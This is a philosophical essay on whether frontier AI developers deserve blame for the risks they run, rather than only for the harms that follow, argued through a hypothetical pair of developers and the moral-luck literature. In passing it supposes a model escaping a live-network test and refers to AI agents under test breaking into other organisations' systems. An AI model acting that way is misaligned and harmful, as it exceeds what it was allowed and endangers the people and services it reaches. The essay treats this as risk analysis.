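# Judging AI developers by the risks they take rather than the outcomes that follow

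## Why some outcomes come too late to judge by

Judging AI developers by risk means praising, blaming or punishing them for the chance of harm their actions create, whether or not harm follows. Courts already treat drunk driving this way, as an offence even when the driver hits no one. For most accidents, though, courts and newspapers wait until somebody gets hurt and then look for the person responsible. Waiting makes least sense for frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some accidents that researchers fear from these models would be so large or irreversible that judging the developer afterwards could do little good.

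### Two developers and one test

Two imaginary frontier developers, Alder and Birch, have each just finished training a model and want to find out how well it can run computer networks without human help. They could test it quickly on a live network, but engineers at both companies correctly estimate a 1% chance that the model would get loose and knock out hospitals and power stations across a continent, killing about 40,000 people. Testing it on a sealed copy of the network would carry almost no danger but take three weeks longer. Both companies choose the quick test. Alder gets its results and releases its model in the spring. Birch's model gets loose, and 40,000 people die.

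The two companies knew, intended and did the same things. Is Birch worse than Alder? And if Birch had never existed, would anyone have found fault with Alder?

*Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* (Keating, 2006) retells a smaller pair of this kind, invented by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Two drivers, Fate and Fortune, each glance at a shoe sale in a shop window. Fortune looks back at the road and drives on. Fate hits a motorcyclist, who will spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair and sues for $5 million, enough to bankrupt Fate.

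Their carelessness is slight and common, so it is easy to feel mostly pity for Fate. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes more serious carelessness with the same odds as Alder's. A taxi driver proposes to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers can call the driver reckless without waiting to see whether the car lands. Häggström compares the driver with the head of OpenAI deciding whether to release GPT-5, and admits that the comparison is loose. Nobody has a reliable figure for the danger of a new AI model, far more lives are at stake, and the taxi driver at least asked the passengers. The agreed figure of 1% is therefore the least realistic part of the Alder and Birch case, but it separates doubts about the size of the risk from doubts about the result.

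### Risk, near-misses and the time of judging

*Risk and Responsibility in Context* (Placani and Broadhead, 2024) explains that in everyday speech a risk is something bad that may or may not happen. Specialists often mean a number instead, either the probability of the bad event or that probability multiplied by the event's severity. For the quick test, the probability is 1% and the product is 0.01 × 40,000, or 400 expected deaths. Risk imposition is acting in a way that exposes other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs, so Alder imposed exactly as much risk as Birch.

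Judging a decision ex ante means using only what the developer knew, or could have found out, before the outcome. Judging it ex post means using knowledge of the outcome as well. The two judgments can differ even on whether a risk existed. Before the first atomic explosion, in July 1945, some physicists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The three who studied the problem thought this very unlikely, but their report, as Häggström recounts, ended by calling for more work. The test went ahead without igniting the atmosphere, and physicists now know that it could not have done so.

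In the ordinary sense of the word, the explosion perhaps never carried a risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of a grass snake, which has no poison and so poses no risk of poisoning, even to somebody who doesn't know whether it is poisonous. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, says the explosion did carry a risk, because disaster had some probability given what was known at the time, and people can only base decisions on what they know. Ex ante judgment requires Bostrom's sense of "risk". Developers can then deserve criticism for gambling on a danger that later turns out never to have existed, which they may find uncomfortable.

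A near-miss is an event that, partly by chance, caused no harm or much less than it could have. Alder's test was not a near-miss, because nothing went wrong. It would have been one if the model had escaped and stopped only because a hospital's server happened to be down for repairs. A risk that passes without incident is harder to investigate than a near-miss, because it leaves only plans and emails, with no damage, logs or frightened engineers.

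### What goes wrong with waiting

Courts judge fatal road accidents after the event without much trouble, even though death is irreversible. Dependants receive money, the driver loses a licence, and other drivers take note. Irreversible harm is therefore a reason to act early, but it cannot be the whole case against waiting. Bostrom distinguishes endurable disasters, which victims can recover from or find ways to cope with, from terminal ones, which destroy them or cripple them for good. A road death is terminal for one person but endurable for everybody else, and the later verdict is worth having because those other people can still benefit from it. The larger the share of a society a disaster destroys, the less a later verdict can put right.

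A company would run out of money well before that point. If each death were priced at the $5 million that Waldron's motorcyclist asked for, Birch would owe $200 billion for the deaths alone. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) describes an extreme version of the problem, in which few parties, if any, could be held to account after an AI catastrophe, and notes that governments would be judgment-proof too in an existential disaster. Once a company stands to lose everything it has, the threat of a lawsuit does not grow with further deaths.

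Owners also stand to lose future profits if their firm fails. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes an economic model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which firms take this loss into account. In that model, a firm whose main danger is a ruinous lawsuit may take even more care than a firm with ample funds, while a firm whose main danger is poor profits takes less care than you would expect from its inability to pay damages. A developer that is losing money to keep up with its rivals probably resembles the second kind of firm.

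If an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to judge its developers. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the legal case that designers who go ahead despite a grave risk should bear heightened responsibility, but concedes that the point may look moot if a superintelligent system went on to end humanity. Bostrom similarly remarks in a footnote that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since no winner could collect. A charge of risking extinction can therefore be heard only if extinction has not happened, so a judge who goes only by results would acquit every defendant, however bad the odds were.

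Waiting also teaches very little until it is too late. Bostrom argues that trial and error cannot work for existential risks because they offer no opportunity to learn from errors, and a little arithmetic extends the point to quiet successes. Suppose a regulator cannot tell whether a kind of test carries a 1% chance of disaster or a chance of one in a million, and starts by giving the two possibilities equal odds. One test goes well. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the probability that the true figure is 1% becomes

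0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.999999) ≈ 0.497.

A regulator who starts out 50% sure that a test carries a 1% risk of disaster, rather than a much smaller one, would still be 49.7% sure after one clean test. A disaster would raise that to 99.99%, but only after killing 40,000 people. Running more tests doesn't help much, because ruling out a 1% risk at the customary 95% confidence level takes 299 clean tests in a row. If the risk really is 1%, there is a 95% chance that at least one of those 299 tests would end in disaster.

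This argument is weaker when smaller accidents of the same kind come first. Gabriel Weil writes in a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability handles uninsurable risks badly if such warning shots are unlikely. AI may produce some warning shots, and the 2026 incidents in which AI agents under test broke into other organisations' systems may be examples. But people can learn from a warning shot only if they are willing to judge it by what it could have led to, which is already a step away from judging by outcomes.

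### Four verdicts

The natural defence of Alder is that nobody got hurt. This answers one of four questions that people tend to ask together.

Suppose officials must decide whether to reinforce a bridge that otherwise has a 50% chance of collapsing under one very heavy load. They leave it alone and it holds. Actualists, who judge an act by its actual result, would say the officials decided rightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which gives this example, treats that verdict as contrary to common moral intuitions, and that seems right. The usual alternative is to weigh every possible result by its probability. On that view, Alder and Birch should be judged the same, because each accepted 400 expected deaths to save three weeks.

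An agent who does the wrong thing may have an excuse that reduces or removes the blame. If a contractor had given Alder forged figures that showed no danger, the quick test would still have been dangerous to run, but the contractor would be largely at fault. To explain how results bear on blame, Michael Zimmerman, whose view appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), separates the scope of responsibility (what someone is responsible for) from its degree (how responsible they are). Birch is responsible for 40,000 deaths and Alder for none, so the scope differs. Zimmerman would hold both responsible to the same degree, but other philosophers would not.

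A person can also judge somebody blameworthy without blaming them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) gives the example of a criminal who sees that a partner's crime was wrong but admires the skill of it. An investor could likewise know that Alder gambled with 40,000 lives and admire the nerve it took.

Whether an agent owes compensation depends almost entirely on the result. Fortune and Fate were equally careless, but Fortune owes nothing and Fate owes $5 million. Alder likewise has nobody to pay. An agent can also owe compensation without being at fault. Keating points out that strict liability holds people liable for harm that their activity causes, while negligence law holds them liable only for harm that their faulty conduct causes. Endörfer, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, sees compensation as a likely part of any compromise over highly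 beneficial activities that hurt some people and that nobody could defensibly prohibit. If a developer can owe compensation without having done wrong, the fact that it owes none is poor evidence that it acted well.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why a criminal should be punished less than another who is equally dangerous and equally wicked because the harm he intended happened not to occur. American law mostly does punish attempted murder less than murder, although the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal statutes, prescribes equal punishment for some attempts and completed crimes. Sanctions also serve purposes such as deterrence, so they need not follow blame exactly. A regulator might order both companies to stop live-network tests even if it thinks Birch is guiltier. Alder may need the order more, because Birch has seen the harm its procedure can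 do, while Alder has concluded that the procedure works.

### A weak thesis and a strong one

The claim that developers should answer for their risks has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a badly judged risk is enough for blame, so Alder deserves some, though Birch may deserve more. In the strong form, the outcome adds nothing to blame, so Alder deserves exactly as much as Birch. The strong form assumes that two people should not be judged morally different when they otherwise differ only in things outside their control. Whether that is true in general is the problem of moral luck. The kind that applies to Alder and Birch is resultant luck, which is luck in how an action turns out.

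The strong form says the outcome adds nothing to a developer's blame. If that is true and Birch is to blame for the risk it ran, then Alder is to blame as well, which is the weak form. The weak form does not imply the strong one, since someone can accept it and still think 40,000 deaths make Birch far guiltier. The weak form is enough for a regulator who must act before any disaster. The strong form matters mainly after a disaster, when people have to decide how much of their anger at Birch is a reaction to its bad luck.

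Even the weak form asks for more blame than people usually hand out. Keating cites a 1970 study by the US Department of Transportation in which a "good" driver in Washington, one with no accident in five years, made at least nine errors in five minutes of driving. Nobody wants to denounce every such driver. Nor could people live their lives, as Keating also observes, if they might never put others in any peril. A defender of the weak form can reply that blame should grow with the risk, so that a glance at a shop window earns very little of it and 400 expected deaths for three weeks' advantage earn a great deal. That reply needs some way of telling a badly judged risk from an acceptable one. Anyone who means to judge a developer in Alder's position, whether as a court, a regulator, a board member or a citizen, therefore has several things to settle, roughly in this order:

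1. Decide whether the outcome, if there has been one, may change the blame, and whether people who were exposed to the risk and escaped it have a complaint of their own.
2. Estimate how large the risk was, from what the developer could have known beforehand.
3. Compare that estimate with a standard for how much risk is too much.
4. Find out what the developer actually knew, since consciously disregarding a serious risk (recklessness) is worse than failing to notice one (negligence), and an honest error may deserve no blame.
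5. If there was a near-miss, decide when to blame the developer and when to protect the report, because companies that expect punishment may stop reporting.
6. Choose the sanction, which may be a penalty that does not wait for harm or an award of damages that takes account of the catastrophe that did not happen.

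## Whether the outcome should change the blame

Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century economist and moral philosopher, held that people ultimately deserve praise or blame for an action only because of the intention behind it. If he was right, the 40,000 deaths add nothing to Birch's guilt. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith also noticed that people's actual judgments often depend on how things turn out. Philosophers still disagree about whether to reject those judgments or Smith's principle.

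### The drunk drivers and the lorry driver

Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel gave the problem its modern form in two articles in the 1970s. Williams introduced the term "moral luck" and expected it to sound like a contradiction, because many people think morality is the one part of life that luck can't affect. They usually assume something like the control principle: we may assess people morally only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. If a woman steps on your toes and you learn that somebody pushed her, you stop blaming her. If two drivers take every precaution and one of them kills a dog that runs into the road, you don't think worse of that driver than of the other.

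Everyday practice seems to depart from the principle when somebody is at fault. In *The Case Against Moral Luck*, the legal philosophers Enoch and Marmor describe two men, Arnold and Brian, who drive home from a party knowing that they have drunk too much. Both run a red light. Nobody is around when Arnold does it, but Brian hits and kills a pedestrian. Most jurisdictions would punish Brian much more harshly. He will probably feel remorse for years, while Arnold can resolve never to do it again and move on. Yet they differ only in whether somebody was crossing the road, which neither man controlled.

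Williams was especially interested in how such people see themselves. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own feels what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander does not feel, however sorry the bystander may be. It includes the thought that things would have gone much better if he himself had acted otherwise, and often a wish to make amends to the people harmed. Most of us would think badly of Brian if he felt none of this.

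Resultant luck separates Arnold from Brian, but Nagel pointed out that luck also determines which situations people face (circumstantial luck) and what sort of people they are (constitutive luck), and that their choices have causes they did not choose (causal luck). A man who collaborated with the Nazis in the 1930s might have led a blameless life if his employer had moved him to Argentina in 1929. Nagel thought that if people are responsible only for what luck has not affected, almost nothing is left to judge them for. Anyone who uses the control principle to argue that Alder and Birch are equally to blame therefore has to explain why the principle doesn't make both of them blameless.

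### The case against counting the result

Enoch and Marmor argue that Brian's character is no worse than Arnold's, because both men were equally irresponsible when they drove off and nothing that happened later could change that. Brian's drive was a worse event, but only in the way that one earthquake is worse than another because it kills more people. Pointing out that Brian killed someone and Arnold didn't is not enough to show that Brian is more to blame. If the pedestrian had been about to invent a cure for AIDS, Brian would also have prevented the cure, but few people would hold him responsible for millions of deaths. Many descriptions are true of the same action, and anyone who blames Brian more still has to show which of them he must answer for.

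Enoch and Marmor think agents answer for what they could have foreseen when they acted. People know that drunk drivers may kill somebody, so on this view Arnold and Brian, who both drove drunk, are equally to blame, even though only Brian killed someone. A third driver, Cynthia, is as cautious as anyone could be, but she kills a pedestrian who steps out unexpectedly. Judging by results alone would group Cynthia with Brian. If we judge by what the drivers could have foreseen, Arnold belongs with Brian and Cynthia is blameless, which is surely the better grouping. This doesn't quite settle the argument, because a believer in resultant luck can accept the same grouping and add that results increase blame only where there was already some fault.

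Zimmerman's distinction between scope and degree, from the previous section, is meant to answer this opponent. On that distinction, Brian has more to answer for than Arnold but is no more to blame. You might object that having more to answer for is the same as being more to blame, as it is for a burglar who robs two houses instead of one. But the burglar is more to blame because he made two decisions to rob, whereas Brian made only one decision, the same one as Arnold, and has more to answer for because of the pedestrian's timing.

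People who deny resultant luck need to explain why the two men don't seem equally to blame, if in fact they are. One explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Norvin Richards among others, is that results are evidence of what someone intended or how careful they were, which we rarely know exactly. A killer's success is some sign that he was serious, and a crash is some sign that the driver was drunker or less attentive than the one who got home. Richards thinks that if we knew two people were alike in these ways, we would stop treating them differently. Enoch and Marmor partly agree, but they note that other evidence may outweigh the crash and might even show that lucky Arnold was the more reckless of the two.

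In the invented case of Alder and Birch, there is nothing more to learn about the risk because the engineers' 1% is correct by stipulation. A real investigator would know much less, and the evidence would be lopsided, as it was for the regulator in the previous section. Hearing of 40,000 deaths would give the investigator good reason to suspect that Birch ran a serious risk, but hearing of no deaths would give almost no reason to think well of Alder. People who use outcomes in place of other evidence tend to think well of Alder as readily as they suspect Birch.

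Enoch and Marmor also separate blameworthiness from what they call blame-related reactions, such as punishment, public condemnation and remorse. Evidence can settle whether Brian is blameworthy, but whether to punish him is a practical question that also depends on other considerations, so two equally blameworthy people can merit different treatment. Who should bear the loss when a gamble fails is also a separate question from who is to blame. An investor has to bear her own loss even if the investment was sensible.

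Agent-regret is harder to explain away, because few people would want Brian to give it up. Enoch and Marmor imagine that you stand before two identical handles. One will save a hundred people who will otherwise die, the other does nothing, and you have time to pull only one. You guess, as you should, and guess wrong. They say it is much less clear that you ought to feel agent-regret in this case, because you have no doubt about your own conduct, whereas Brian can always wonder whether he was more reckless than he remembers.

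I expect most people who pulled the wrong handle would sleep badly for a long time, and many of us would find it strange if they didn't. Enoch and Marmor are willing to call such self-reproach irrational, which seems harsh. They don't need to, because Williams himself ascribed agent-regret to a lorry driver who had done nothing wrong. The feeling therefore can't be a measure of blame, even when it is fitting.

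Matt Talbert published an argument in 2024 that compares two pairs of assassins. In one pair, either bullet alone would have killed the victim. In the other, the victim is hardier and both bullets are needed. Philosophers disagree about which assassins contribute more to the death, because the answer depends on what causation is. Talbert finds it implausible that we should need a theory of causation to decide how blameworthy an assassin is, or that changing our minds about the theory should change our opinion of the assassins. And if the size of an agent's contribution to a death makes no difference to the degree of blame, it is hard to see how the death itself could. Carolina Sartorio and Sarah Bernstein, who devised cases of this sort, hold instead that a larger causal contribution means more responsibility. The question has some practical importance for accidents with AI systems. Investigators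 could argue for years over how much of a disaster was due to Birch's model and how much to a hospital's neglected server, and it would be odd if they had to finish before anyone could say how badly Birch had behaved.

Enoch also compares moral judgment with judgments of ordinary good sense. When a basketball coach picks a player for the last shot of a tied game, we can ask how well she chose, given the odds available to her, whether or not the ball goes in. Enoch thinks we have reason to ask the same kind of question in morality, because how well somebody chose predicts their future conduct better than one result does. A board deciding whether to keep Alder's chief executive would want to know how well the executive had chosen, given the odds at the time.

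### The case for counting it

Michael Moore, a philosopher of criminal law, starts from the feelings that Enoch and Marmor try to accommodate. We resent people who harm us more than people who nearly do, and we feel guiltier when we have caused harm. When we face a decision, its consequences also seem to matter to whether we are choosing well. Moore thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy.

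Moore also doubts that ordinary people accept Nagel's version of the control principle. He says that by luck we usually mean a freak event, far from what normally happens. A gunman who aims and hits his target is not unlucky in this sense, even though he didn't control the wind, but he is lucky if his bullet meets a sudden hurricane-force gust. So morality may disregard freak events without disregarding everything outside our control. It isn't obvious what this implies for Birch. A 1% chance is rare enough to look like a freak event, but Birch's engineers had predicted this accident and estimated its probability. On Moore's account, I think the deaths would count toward Birch's blame, though less clearly than hitting the target counts toward the gunman's.

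Moore's opponents ask how a result can change how much someone is to blame after they have finished acting. Michael Otsuka has perhaps the most attractive answer. He holds that people are blameworthy only if they had enough control to have been entirely blameless. Cynthia is not to blame, because she suffered what he calls brute luck. Brian had that control, because he could have taken a taxi. Once people freely take a wrongful gamble, Otsuka argues, its outcome can raise their blame, much as a gambler at a casino has no complaint about losing. Birch could have used the sealed copy of the network and waited three weeks, so it can hardly object that holding the deaths against it is unfair.

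However, a gambler who loses at a casino loses money, but nobody thinks he is more of a fool than a gambler who placed the same bet and won. The comparison supports making Birch bear the costs more clearly than it supports thinking Birch guiltier. Otsuka also argues that a man whose dog is killed by a reckless driver may reasonably feel more resentment toward the driver than a man whose dog escapes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the opposing reply that extra resentment may be understandable without being justified.

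Many who reject resultant luck still think that the unlucky agent owes more than the lucky one. Susan Wolf writes of a "nameless virtue" of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, even beyond what one is strictly responsible for. It resembles generosity, since it involves giving more than justice requires. Margaret Urban Walker goes further and rejects the control principle, partly because people who accepted responsibility only for what they controlled could not be relied on for the huge amount of caring, repairing and cleaning up that human lives depend on. On either view Birch should apologise and help rebuild the hospitals, and Alder has no damage to repair. (Whether Alder owes something to the people it exposed is the subject of the next section.)

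Owing more in apology and repair does not by itself make Birch more to blame, just as a larger debt under strict liability is not by itself a sign of greater fault. Moore thinks that once we grant that people should blame themselves more for worse results, we have no good reason to deny moral luck. Darren Domsky makes a related objection to Wolf, that we don't merely want Brian to be harder on himself but think him more blameworthy. But Cynthia might well visit the dead man's family and offer to pay for the funeral, and nobody would take that as a confession.

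### If circumstances count, why not results?

Another argument for resultant luck starts from other kinds of luck. Most philosophers in this debate accept that circumstances can affect blame, so that a judge who takes a bribe is guiltier than an equally corrupt colleague who was never offered one. Moore argues that they must then accept resultant luck too, because "luck is luck". Hartman, in *Accepting Moral Luck*, agrees with Moore's conclusion but finds this reason inadequate. The two camps disagree about whether all luck is alike, so Moore has only restated his position.

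Zimmerman avoids the inconsistency by denying that circumstances affect blame either. In one example, George shoots Henry after an insult. Georg would have shot Henrik for the same reason, but he is deaf and never heard Henrik's insults. Zimmerman holds Georg just as responsible as George, even though there is nothing he is responsible *for*. The control principle then applies almost everywhere, but this means that all of us are blameworthy because of countless things we would have done in other circumstances.

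Hartman objects to blaming people for what they would have done in other circumstances. He imagines Charles, who has never gambled recklessly but would gamble away his family's savings at a casino if he lost his job. An angel tells his wife Jan this, and she blames him for it. Charles, who still has his job and finds such gambling repugnant, would be bewildered. On the account Hartman adopts, to blame someone is to protest against the moral claim implicit in their behaviour, and Charles has done nothing that implies the claim Jan is protesting against. This seems right, and the same reasoning applies to developers. A small laboratory that would have run the quick test if it could have afforded to train such a model may have a worrying culture, but it has not put anybody's life at risk.

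In his longer defence of moral luck, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, Hartman argues from luck in circumstances to luck in results by comparing three people who plan to kill. Sneezy has a gun but sneezes and cannot pull the trigger. Off-Target fires, but a bird intercepts the bullet. Bulls-Eye fires and kills. If Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target, then by analogy Off-Target should be less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye. One reply is that Sneezy and Off-Target are equally blameworthy. Luck in circumstances clearly seems to matter for the collaborator and his counterpart in Argentina, who never came close to collaborating, but their case is much less like that of Off-Target and Bulls-Eye.

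Suppose a third frontier developer, Cedar, ordered the same quick test as Alder and Birch, but a power cut stopped it from starting. Cedar looks as bad as Alder to me, while the small laboratory doesn't. If that is right, we can draw the line between luck that affects blame and luck that doesn't at the decision to go ahead. Hartman's account of blame gives this line some support. A critic would protest the developer's assumption that it may risk 40,000 lives to save three weeks, and all three companies acted on that assumption. But Hartman separately defends the greater blame of the driver who kills, so he need not accept this use of his argument. The line wouldn't satisfy Nagel either, because luck also helped determine who was in a position to order the test.

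### Lewis's penal lottery

Someone who is sure that Arnold and Brian are equally to blame still has to account for a legal system that treats them very differently. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), Lewis looks for a justification for punishing attempted murder less severely than murder. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy with equal malice and effort. Dee hits and Dum misses. The court puts Dee to death and gives Dum a short prison sentence.

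Lewis finds no good reason for this in what the two men deserve, the need to deter others or the danger the men pose. He considers the idea, close to Richards's point about evidence, that success is a sign of a more wholehearted attempt, but he thinks it is a poor sign. He argues that if old people turned out to be more wholehearted criminals than young ones, we would not think it just to punish attempted murderers in proportion to their age, even if age were a better guide to wholeheartedness than success.

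He himself proposes that the courts are running a lottery without realising it. He argues for this by describing six systems of punishment, each slightly different from the one before, and claiming that no step from one to the next makes a difference to justice.

1. Every attempted murderer, successful or not, must draw a straw, and those who draw a short one die. The odds match the risk the criminal imposed. If he gave his victim an 80% chance of dying, he draws from eight short straws and two long ones.
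2. An official draws the straws before the trial and keeps the result secret unless the court convicts.
3. The official announces the result immediately, so everybody may know during the trial that this defendant will live even if the court finds him guilty.
4. To make sure that people still take the trial seriously, the winners of the draw now get a short prison sentence instead of going free.
5. The official gives up straws and re-enacts the crime with a volunteer as the victim. If the volunteer dies, the criminal has lost. A good re-enactment carries the same risk as the original, so the court no longer needs to work out what the risk was.
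6. The original crime serves as its own re-enactment. If the victim died, the criminal dies, and if the victim lived, he gets the short sentence.

The sixth system is the one we already have. On this view, Dee and Dum receive the same punishment, which is a short sentence plus a risk of death equal to the risk they imposed. Dee's victim dies, and that death is both the harm Dee did and what makes him lose the draw. Lewis thinks this is why people confuse losing with being guiltier.

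Lewis considers arguments for and against the view that this kind of lottery is just. The objection is that equally guilty people end up with very unequal fates. One defence is that courts equalise what they impose and do not try to equalise suffering. If one prisoner gets lung cancer, for example, nobody arranges for the others to get it too. Another defence is that we happily use lotteries to share out burdens that we cannot divide. Lewis judges that the defence has the better arguments but that "truth and justice" are somehow on the side of the objection. He suspects that the practice is unjust and admits that he cannot say why.

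If the lottery is just, the law can punish Birch more than Alder while holding them equally to blame. This doesn't support Moore or Hartman, because on Lewis's account the loser is no guiltier than the winner. It also gives very little support to a system that looks for a culprit only after harm occurs. Alder does risk punishment under such a system when it runs the test, but no court ever declares it guilty, and Lewis thinks courts express society's abhorrence of the crime through that declaration. That is why his fourth system sentences the winners too. The risk of punishment also fails to match the risk imposed when the offender is a company. Lewis's murderer faces a chance of death for imposing a chance of death, while Birch faces at worst a 1% chance of bankruptcy for a 1% chance of killing 40,000 people.

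### Surgeons, bathtubs and lead paint

Much of the argument so far relies on claims about what people ordinarily think, which psychologists can test. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked participants about hypothetical decisions, including a surgeon's decision to perform a risky operation with a known chance of success. Participants learned whether the patient had lived or died, then rated the quality of the surgeon's decision. They rated it lower when the patient had died, an effect called outcome bias. Since they already knew the odds, they learned nothing new from the death about whether the surgeon had been right to operate.

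*No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2019) summarises a finding Fiery Cushman reported in 2008, that outcomes strongly influenced how much people blamed and punished an agent but only marginally influenced whether they thought the action wrong or impermissible. Someone who believes in resultant luck would be fairly comfortable with that finding, and would say that Arnold and Brian did the same wrong but that Brian is more to blame for it.

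Kneer and Machery suspected that the result depended on how many cases each person saw. In most earlier experiments, each participant read about either the lucky agent or the unlucky one, so nobody compared the two. They wrote two stories in which a mother leaves her two-year-old son beside a filling bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one, Beth returns to find her son standing where she left him, and in the other, Anna returns to find hers drowned. In one study, 196 American participants recruited online each read one story and rated the mother on seven-point scales. In another, 95 participants read both stories and rated both mothers.

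| Judgment | Effect of the outcome when people read one story (in standard deviations) | People who rated both mothers identically when they read both |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 89% |
| Blameworthiness | 0.39 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 (not statistically significant) | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 64% |

People who saw only Anna were harder on her than people who saw only Beth were on Beth. Most of those who saw both mothers said the two were equally blameworthy, although about a third would still have punished them differently. Of another 89 participants who were asked directly, 87% agreed that Anna was just as blameworthy as Beth, but only 52% agreed that the two deserved the same punishment.

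Kneer and Machery repeated the comparison using a toymaker who doesn't test paint bought from a company that has had trouble with lead. In the unlucky version, three children die. Among 320 people who read both versions, 83% found the two toymakers equally blameworthy and 55% would have punished them equally. Unlike in Cushman's study, judgments of blame resembled judgments of wrongness rather than judgments of punishment. This may be partly because Cushman asked about "blame" and Kneer and Machery asked about being "blameworthy", which Cushman told them could matter. The difference roughly matches Enoch and Marmor's distinction between a reaction and the fault it responds to.

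A further study with 566 participants examined why people who read about Anna judged the mother more harshly than people who read about Beth. Both groups had similar views of what the mother knew and believed. But those who read about Anna put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, against 47% among those who read about Beth, and agreed more strongly that the mother should have seen the danger. Kneer and Machery attribute these differences to hindsight bias and conclude that the harsher verdict on Anna is a mistake that people correct once they see both cases.

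Moore's argument for resultant luck relies on ordinary resentment and guilt, and these experiments weaken it somewhat. If people are harsher on Anna largely because they overestimate the danger, Moore no longer has the best explanation of their harshness. The experiments also cast doubt on Hartman's claim that common sense contradicts itself by holding both that the reckless drivers are equally blameworthy and that they are not. Kneer and Machery even say that there may be no puzzle about blame for philosophers to solve.

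That goes too far, because the figures measure what people believe, and most people could be wrong. Hartman explicitly does not base his case on the intuition that the driver who kills is more blameworthy, so he loses little if few people share it. The punishment results also count against the view that reflection removes the effect of outcomes, since between a third and a half of the participants still punished unequally with both stories in front of them. Enoch and Marmor can explain that, because they allow other reasons for punishing, but so can someone who thinks the unlucky agent deserves more punishment. And reading two short stories that differ in one detail side by side may encourage people to be consistent more than it reveals what they would feel if the child were theirs.

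A defender might add that the people who read only about Anna were being reasonable, because nobody had told them how likely an accident was and a drowning is some evidence that drowning was likely. Kneer and Machery reply that negligence, in law and in most ethics, depends on the probability at the time of acting. The defence is even weaker for Baron and Hershey's surgeon, because the participants knew the odds in advance and still rated the decision worse when the outcome was bad.

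Whichever camp is right, anyone judging a real developer is in the same position as the people who read only one story. Another version of Kneer and Machery's experiment suggests a remedy. They told 140 people about a single toymaker and asked them to imagine two endings, one with deaths and one without, and to judge both. Most gave the same answers about blame in each case. A board reviewing Alder's test could do the same by having somebody write out the ending in which the model escaped, then asking whether the minutes of the approval meeting would still look acceptable.

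### Where both camps agree about Alder

Hardly anyone in this dispute thinks that Arnold is innocent. Enoch and Marmor hold that he is as blameworthy as Brian. Otsuka thinks that an assassin who misses is blameworthy, though less so than one who hits, and Hartman says that a reckless driver who kills is *more* blameworthy than one who is merely reckless. Even Henning Jensen regards lucky and unlucky drivers as equally culpable. He argues against blaming the lucky ones as severely because people could hardly function if everyone blamed them harshly for every small risk.

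The real dissenters are the sceptics who conclude from the control principle that nobody is ever morally responsible for anything. They would excuse Alder, but they would also excuse Birch, despite the 40,000 deaths. Their view therefore doesn't support blaming developers for disasters while excusing those whose gambles happen to turn out well. Anyone defending that position would have to hold that a wrongful gamble carries no blame until it goes wrong, and that the gambler then becomes guilty of something very serious. Moore and Otsuka instead treat a bad result as adding to the blame for a choice that was already bad.

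The weak thesis, that a badly judged risk is enough for blame, depends only on what Moore and Otsuka agree on with Enoch and Marmor. A believer in resultant luck might think the deaths account for nine-tenths of Birch's blame. Alder would then deserve a tenth as much blame as Birch, which is still a great deal because Birch killed 40,000 people.

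## Whether a risk that never comes true wrongs anyone

On nearly every view in the previous section, Alder deserves some blame for its quick test, but it is less clear who is entitled to complain. Nobody died, the hospitals kept their power, and the patients never heard about the test. Private lawsuits usually require that someone was harmed. In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Perry (2023) quote the legal scholar Claire Finkelstein, who writes that in tort (the law of private wrongs) "there can be no damages if no one has been harmed". Some people have still sued over a risk of future injury, and courts disagree about whether to hear these cases. In *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, Scheuerman (2024) thinks such people should get no compensation, because a risk alone does not set back anyone's interests.

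The objection can apply to more than money. If nobody was hurt, perhaps Alder wronged nobody, and no particular person can demand an apology or even an explanation. A regulator might still forbid such tests, but only for the general good.

### The sleeper

Philosophers usually test this objection with a case in which the person put at risk is asleep. *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (Bowen 2022) discusses a version in which a woman goes into her housemate's room and plays Russian roulette on her. The gun doesn't fire, and the woman never does it again. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) uses a similar case in which the sleeper never finds out, so she isn't frightened and doesn't buy a new lock.

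She seems to have a strong complaint. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, the philosopher Martin Smith (2024) points out that no amount of fun could justify the game, that a passer-by could use force to stop it, and that the state could punish the player. These are typical signs that somebody has infringed a right.

The people Alder put at risk differ from the sleeper in three ways that matter. Nobody aimed anything at them, there were many of them, and each was in little danger. If the continent has 400 million inhabitants, a 1% chance of 40,000 deaths gives the average inhabitant a one-in-a-million chance of dying. The sleeper faces a one-in-six chance from a six-chamber revolver with one bullet.

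### Is the risk itself a harm?

The simplest argument that the sleeper has a complaint is that the risk itself harmed her. *Is Risk a Harm?* (Finkelstein 2003) defends this view. As Bowen presents the argument, people want not to be at risk, and their lives go worse when they don't get what they want. The player therefore makes the sleeper worse off even though the chamber is empty.

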